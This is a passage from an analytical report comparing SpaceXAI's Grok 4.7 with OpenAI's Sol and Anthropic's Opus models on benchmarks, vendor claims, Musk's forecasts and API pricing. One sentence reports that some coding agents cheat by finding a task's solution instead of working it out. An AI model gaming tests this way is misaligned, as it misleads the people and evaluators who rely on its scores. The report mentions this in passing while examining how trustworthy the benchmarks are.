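The differences between SpaceXAI's and Artificial Analysis' scores don't consistently favor Grok. SpaceXAI reports a lower score for Sol on Terminal-Bench but a higher one on AA-Briefcase, and it rates its own Grok 4.6 lower on GDPval than Artificial Analysis does. Elo ratings shift when new models join the comparison, and the two companies may have used different versions of the tests. Most of the differences are too small to matter, but Artificial Analysis' Terminal-Bench score for Sol puts it two points ahead of Grok 4.7, so Grok wins four of the seven tests instead of five.

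SpaceXAI ran Sol and Fable 5.1 at max effort and Grok 4.7 at xhigh, its highest setting. Apart from DeepSWE, the table therefore compares each rival's highest setting with Grok's. The comparison with Grok 4.6 is less even because SpaceXAI ran that model at high. But moving from high to xhigh barely helped Grok 4.6 in Artificial Analysis' tests. Its AA-Briefcase rating rose by only four points, and its version 4.3 Index score stayed at 44. Most of Grok 4.7's improvement must therefore come from the model itself rather than the higher setting.

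The choice of tests matters more. SpaceXAI selected all seven, and only AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench are also in version 5 of the Index. A single test can change a ranking a lot. In SpaceXAI's GDPval chart, Grok 4.7 is rated 1,695 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,542, which implies that Grok would win 71 percent of comparisons between them. Yet Pillai places Grok 4.7 clearly below Astra overall. SpaceXAI included Astra in its charts for office work and electrical engineering but left it out of the main results table.

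SpaceXAI also advertises two safety results for Grok 4.7. It reports the top score, 62.4 percent, on a biosafety test from LatchBio. It also says the model lets through only 3.3 percent of risky hacking requests on HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own test. It gives no score for Opus 5 or Sol on either test, so these results don't help a customer choose between the three.

Comparing models on agent tasks is also difficult because scores depend partly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, selects its input and manages its history. Artificial Analysis publishes separate comparisons of harnesses for this reason. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to work with its own Grok Bot harness, and CursorBench runs every model in Cursor's. A customer who uses a different harness may see a different ranking. SpaceXAI doesn't say which harness it used for the other tests.

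Some agents cheat on coding tasks by finding the solution instead of working it out. Artificial Analysis gives such attempts a score of zero in its coding tests, but SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't mention checking for them.

Scores from tests with similar names aren't always comparable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Opus 5 led Zapier's AutomationBench in July with 26.2 percent. Grok 4.6 scores 67 percent on AutomationBench-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs. The two versions use different scales, so the gap doesn't mean that Grok 4.6 is more than twice as good as Opus 5 at office automation.

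### Musk's forecasts

In August, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after further training on a large collection of SpaceX data, according to Axios. He expected the model within three to four weeks, but SpaceXAI released it almost six weeks after Grok 4.6.

The fairest test of this forecast compares Grok 4.7 with the models available when he made it. One of them, Opus 5, still scores nine points higher than Grok 4.7 on the Intelligence Index, so the forecast was wrong even without counting stronger models that came out later. It was closest to right about Sol, which Grok 4.7 beats on most of SpaceXAI's tests but not on most of the independent tests with known results.

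Musk later made a more modest forecast, that Grok 4.7 would be about level with Opus 5. This fits the CursorBench result and is close to the estimate for office projects, but it is too generous for performance across the whole Index. SpaceXAI's launch description, "highly competitive in its class", is easier to defend but harder to test.

### How close Grok 4.7 is to each rival

Pillai's judgment that Grok 4.7 comes close to both rivals holds for Sol, but for Opus 5 it depends on the work.

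| Kind of work | Compared with Claude Opus 5 | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Level on CursorBench | Ahead on CursorBench, about level on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench |
| Office projects | Probably slightly behind | Clearly ahead |
| Legal work | No direct comparison | Far ahead, though both fail most tasks |
| Electrical engineering | No direct comparison | Far ahead, according to SpaceXAI |
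| Clinical reasoning | No direct comparison | Slightly behind |
| Physics and scientific computing | Probably behind | Probably behind |
| Intelligence Index | Nine points behind | About level, by estimate |

For a company choosing between Grok 4.7 and Sol, the type of work matters more than the overall score. Grok is better for legal drafting and long office projects, while Sol is probably better for scientific work and extracting information from difficult documents.

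The choice between Grok 4.7 and Opus 5 is harder because SpaceXAI published few direct comparisons. A team that writes code in Cursor can expect similar results from both and pay about half as much per task with Grok. For other work, Opus 5 is the safer choice until a team has tried both models on its own tasks.

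## How rivals' price cuts and new models changed the comparison

Grok's input and output prices stayed at $2 and $6 from July until at least October 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic lowered theirs. SpaceXAI's claim of "half the price" would have understated the difference in July. It was about right when Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, but wrong a day later for OpenAI's newest Sol model.

The table shows Grok's blended price over time as a share of the newest Sol and Opus models' prices, using the seven-two-one mix from earlier. The figures are based on the assumptions that Opus 4.8 had the same cache price as Opus 5 and that Grok's prices did not change through November.

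| Date | What changed | Grok relative to the newest Sol | Grok relative to the newest Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 | 28% | 31% |
| 30 July | OpenAI cut the prices of its smaller GPT-5.6 models | 28% | 31% |
| 12 August | SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 and raised its cached input price | 31% | 35% |
| 21 August | OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 35% |
| 21 September | SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 | 44% | 35% |
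| 22 September | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 46% |
| Around the end of September | OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 46% |
| 17 November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol | 92% | 46% |

### The cuts before Grok 4.7

Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He was comparing it with Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $5 for input and $25 for output. But OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, also new that week, was cheaper than Grok 4.5, with the same output price and half the input price.

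Three weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent, to $0.20 and $1.20. It also cut the price of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, to $2 and $12, which matched Grok's input price. Anthropic had planned to raise Claude Sonnet 5's price from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 on 1 September, but on 10 August it made the lower price permanent, according to a note added to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

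OpenAI left Sol alone until 21 August. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the reduction as 20 percent for input and 33.3 percent for output. Grok's share of Sol's price changed as follows:

- Output: from $6 / $30, or one fifth, to $6 / $20, or three tenths.
- Input: from $2 / $5, or two fifths, to $2 / $4, or one half.

Customers who switched from Sol to Grok now saved $14 per million output tokens, down from $24. They no longer saved anything on cached input. Sol's rate for it fell from $0.50 to $0.40, according to *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, while SpaceXAI had just raised Grok's to $0.50.

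OpenAI made this cut nine days after SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, which it had presented as equal to Sol (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). The timing suggests a response to Grok, but OpenAI didn't describe the cut as one.

### The day after the launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Sol about an hour later. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called it a price war. In *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*, Willison (2026) pointed out that Grok 4.7 had launched at half of Sol's input price or less but no longer had any advantage on input price.

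GPT-6 Sol costs $2 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional rates. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI told VentureBeat these prices are permanent. Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, 20 percent less than Opus 5. Its cached input costs $0.20, 60 percent less than Opus 5's.

SpaceXAI's slogan still holds for Opus 5.5 on the two prices companies usually advertise, since Grok's input costs half as much and its output 30 percent as much. But Grok's cached input now costs two and a half times as much as either new rival's.

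For agents, which mostly reread text, this can make Grok the more expensive model. The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens for the same three token mixes used earlier for the older models. The last row includes charges for storing text in the cache. It assumes that OpenAI charges $2.50 for this on each of its new Sol models, the rate that TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol* lists for the latest one.

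| Mix of tokens | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts input to one part output, no caching | $3.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Seven parts cached input, two input, one output | $1.35 | $1.54 | $1.47 | $2.94 |
| 57 parts input to one part output, 90% of the input cached | $0.74 | $0.60 | $0.51 | $1.01 |

With the agent mix, Grok costs about 25 percent more than GPT-6 Sol and almost 50 percent more than GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 Sol. Those two models have the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol, but their cached input costs only $0.10.

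Before storage charges, Grok cost at most half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol if the model wrote at least one token for about every 13 it reread from the cache. GPT-6 Sol's rates are exactly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Grok is now cheaper than GPT-6 Sol only above that same ratio. Grok breaks even with GPT-6.1 Sol at one output token for every 10 cached ones, and is cheaper only above that.

The price gap between Grok and GPT-6 Sol widens on long prompts because Grok's price doubles at 200,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Sol's surcharge starts at 272,000, the same threshold as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A request with 210,000 uncached input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs $0.90 with Grok and $0.47 with GPT-6 Sol. Customers who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT account pay no surcharge for long prompts, and Codex doesn't charge for storing text in the cache.

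### How the new models scored

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol with Opus 5, which Anthropic had replaced an hour earlier. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a news article based on OpenAI's announcement, gives these results:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Sol's cost per task relative to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | Higher score, at xhigh | Lower score, at max | 9% |
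| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 56.4%, at max | Below 56.4% at every setting | 40% |
| OSWorld 2.0 offline (operating a computer) | 60.5%, at xhigh | 60.3%, at medium | About 20% |

Each of GPT-6 Sol's token prices is 40 percent of Opus 5's, so these costs show roughly how the models' token use compared. On Agents' Last Exam, the two must have used similar numbers of tokens, so the whole saving came from lower prices. GPT-6 Sol used about half as many tokens as Opus 5 on OSWorld and less than a quarter as many on AutomationBench.

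GPT-6 Sol isn't ahead of Grok 4.7 on every measure. OpenAI reports 68.8 percent on DeepSWE v1.1, slightly below the 71.0 percent that SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.7. The companies may have run the test differently, but OpenAI's figure is no evidence that GPT-6 Sol beats Grok 4.7 at this kind of work.

GPT-6.1 Sol was a more serious challenge. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of Astra's input and output prices. Pillai had placed Astra clearly above Grok 4.7. If OpenAI's description is accurate, customers could get a stronger model than Grok 4.7 for the same input price and $4 more per million output tokens.

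Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and estimates that it costs about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Lower token prices alone would save 24 percent with the seven-two-one mix and 32 percent with the agent mix. To reach 40 percent, Opus 5.5 would also have to use 12 to 21 percent fewer tokens, which is plausible for a new model.

A 40 percent saving with Opus 5.5 would remove most of Grok's cost advantage on finished tasks. Taking 40 percent off Opus 5's average of $11.82 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index gives about $7.09 for Opus 5.5, compared with $6.18 for Grok 4.7 at high effort and $7.77 at xhigh. On CursorBench 4.0, the same calculation gives $7.17 for Opus 5.5, compared with $6.01 for Grok at xhigh.

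These estimates are based on Opus 5's costs at max effort, and the saving may not hold at that setting. Willison twice asked Opus 5.5 at max effort to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Both times it reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens while still reasoning, and each failed attempt cost $2.56.

Each attempt apparently took a little under 20 minutes, which works out to just over 107 tokens per second. That is well above the 54 that Artificial Analysis recorded for Opus 5 on the same day and the roughly 78 estimated for Grok 4.7 in November. Two requests on launch day are weak evidence, but they make it even less likely that Grok is twice as fast as the current Opus.

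Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 52.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and the test's public leaderboard lists it at 51.8 percent. SpaceXAI reported 38.0 percent for Grok 4.7, so Opus 5 was already about 14 points ahead. Opus 5.5 probably extends that lead, since *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the tests on which the model achieved some of Anthropic's best scores.

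### Prices after September

OpenAI promised to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price "at least through" 21 November. At the end of October, its rate card for business customers still listed $4 for input and $20 for output, with the same date and no later price. It is unclear whether OpenAI then raised the price. Willison expected a 25 percent increase in November, which would return input to $5, but returning output to its old price of $30 would take a 50 percent increase.

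If Sol's prices went back to $5 and $30, Grok's output would again cost one fifth as much as Sol's, and SpaceXAI's slogan would look better than it did at launch. This would matter little to new customers, who could buy GPT-6 Sol for less than half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. It would mostly affect companies that had built products around GPT-5.6 Sol and hadn't yet tested a replacement.

SpaceXAI's price page still showed $2 and $6 for Grok 4.7 on 10 October. Grok 4.7 was the newest SpaceXAI model in Artificial Analysis's tables in late November. No later price change or successor is confirmed.

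By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol at the same prices. TrustList, a software directory, reports a 50 percent batch discount that lowers GPT-6.2 Sol to $1 for input and $5 for output. SpaceXAI offers no batch discount on Grok 4.7, so for work that can wait, even Grok's output costs more than GPT-6.2 Sol's.

Grok kept a price advantage in faster service. Its fast variant costs $4 and $12, while OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-6 Sol costs $4 and $20 and Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 5.5 costs $8 and $40. OpenAI announced its Ultrafast mode in August without a price, and has since set one for GPT-6.1 Sol that charges business customers six times the standard rate, or $12 and $60. TrustList lists a temporary rate of three times the standard price for GPT-6.2 Sol until the end of February 2027.

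### Why prices are so low

OpenAI has published the most evidence for cheaper serving as an explanation for the price cuts, though only for its own models. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that rewriting low-level software helped cut the cost of serving the company's model by 20 percent, and that separate experiments made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If the two gains are independent, the cost of a token falls by about 30 percent (0.8 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70).

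A saving of that size could pay for the August cut to Sol, but it is far too small to explain the 80 percent cut to Luna. OpenAI attributes its lower prices to years of improvements, so some of the savings may be older. Luna had launched only three weeks before the cut, and may also have had a large profit margin at launch. If lower costs were the whole reason for Sol's cut, OpenAI would have had little need to make it temporary.

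SpaceXAI hasn't published comparable figures. It kept the same input and output prices for Grok 4.7 even though its base model is larger, and larger models normally cost more to run. SpaceXAI must therefore have found savings elsewhere or accepted a smaller margin.

Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so other companies can host the same model and compete on price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* reports that these models put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. Outlook Business' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol prices for developers*, which draws on a Reuters report, also mentions Chinese competition in connection with OpenAI's August price cut.

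The price lists that Franzen collected on 22 September make this plausible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $1.32 and $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost less than $1 for either kind of token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max cost the same as Grok 4.7. But Kimi K3, another Chinese model, cost $3 and $15, more than GPT-6 Sol. Some of the cheapest models listed were American, including Meta's Muse Spark at $1.25 and $4.25.

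Competition clearly influenced which prices fell. In September, Astra and Fable 5.1 still cost $10 and $50, and they had few rivals of equal ability. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in the tier below, where Grok competes. This doesn't show whether the pressure came from China, from Grok or from competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

PitchBook estimated in July that a leading model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. At the $7 midpoint, SpaceXAI would lose $1 on every million tokens it sold at $6. PitchBook argues that Musk's rocket business covers such losses. It estimates that his AI business lost over $6 billion in fiscal 2025 and has annualized revenue of about $3.2 billion.

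The estimate is too rough to show whether SpaceXAI is losing money, because at the low end of the range the company breaks even. It also leaves out input, which makes up most of an agent's bill. Grok 4.7 wrote about 70,000 output tokens per task on CursorBench 4.0 at xhigh, so a loss of $1 per million output tokens would come to 7 cents on a task that cost the customer $6.01. Whether SpaceXAI makes money on that task depends almost entirely on the cost of processing the input, which neither SpaceXAI nor PitchBook gives.

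SpaceXAI's large overall loss doesn't prove that it sells tokens below cost, since an AI company also pays for research, training and new data centers. Axios reports that SpaceXAI leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so using its chips to sell Grok cheaply could mean giving up rent from competitors. Its decision to raise the price of cached input in August also fits poorly with a strategy of winning customers at any cost.

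PitchBook was wrong about how far the price cuts would spread. It expected prices to fall only for cheaper models, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept prices up on their expensive ones. It said that a cut of at least 15 percent to either company's flagship price before 31 August would mean a real price war. OpenAI's cut to Sol met that condition ten days before the deadline.

### Whether developers moved to Grok

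There are no reliable public figures on how many developers switched to Grok because of its price. As a rough baseline, PitchBook estimated revenue of $3.2 billion for SpaceXAI, $47 billion for Anthropic and $30 billion for OpenAI, which gives SpaceXAI about 4 percent of the three companies' total. These estimates date from July, before Grok 4.6 and 4.7, and cover the whole AI business, not just sales to developers.

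PitchBook expected Grok to struggle no matter how cheap it was, because SpaceXAI had no widely used workplace product to sell it through. Cursor weakens that argument, since SpaceXAI offered Grok 4.5 on every Cursor plan from the first day, making it available to programmers who were already paying for a coding tool. However, customers in the European Union couldn't use Grok 4.5 at launch.

Grok 4.7 also had very little time to attract customers on price. It came out on 21 September, and the next day Willison made two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, his defaults for coding. A company that began testing Grok 4.7 on launch day had both alternatives before it could have finished.
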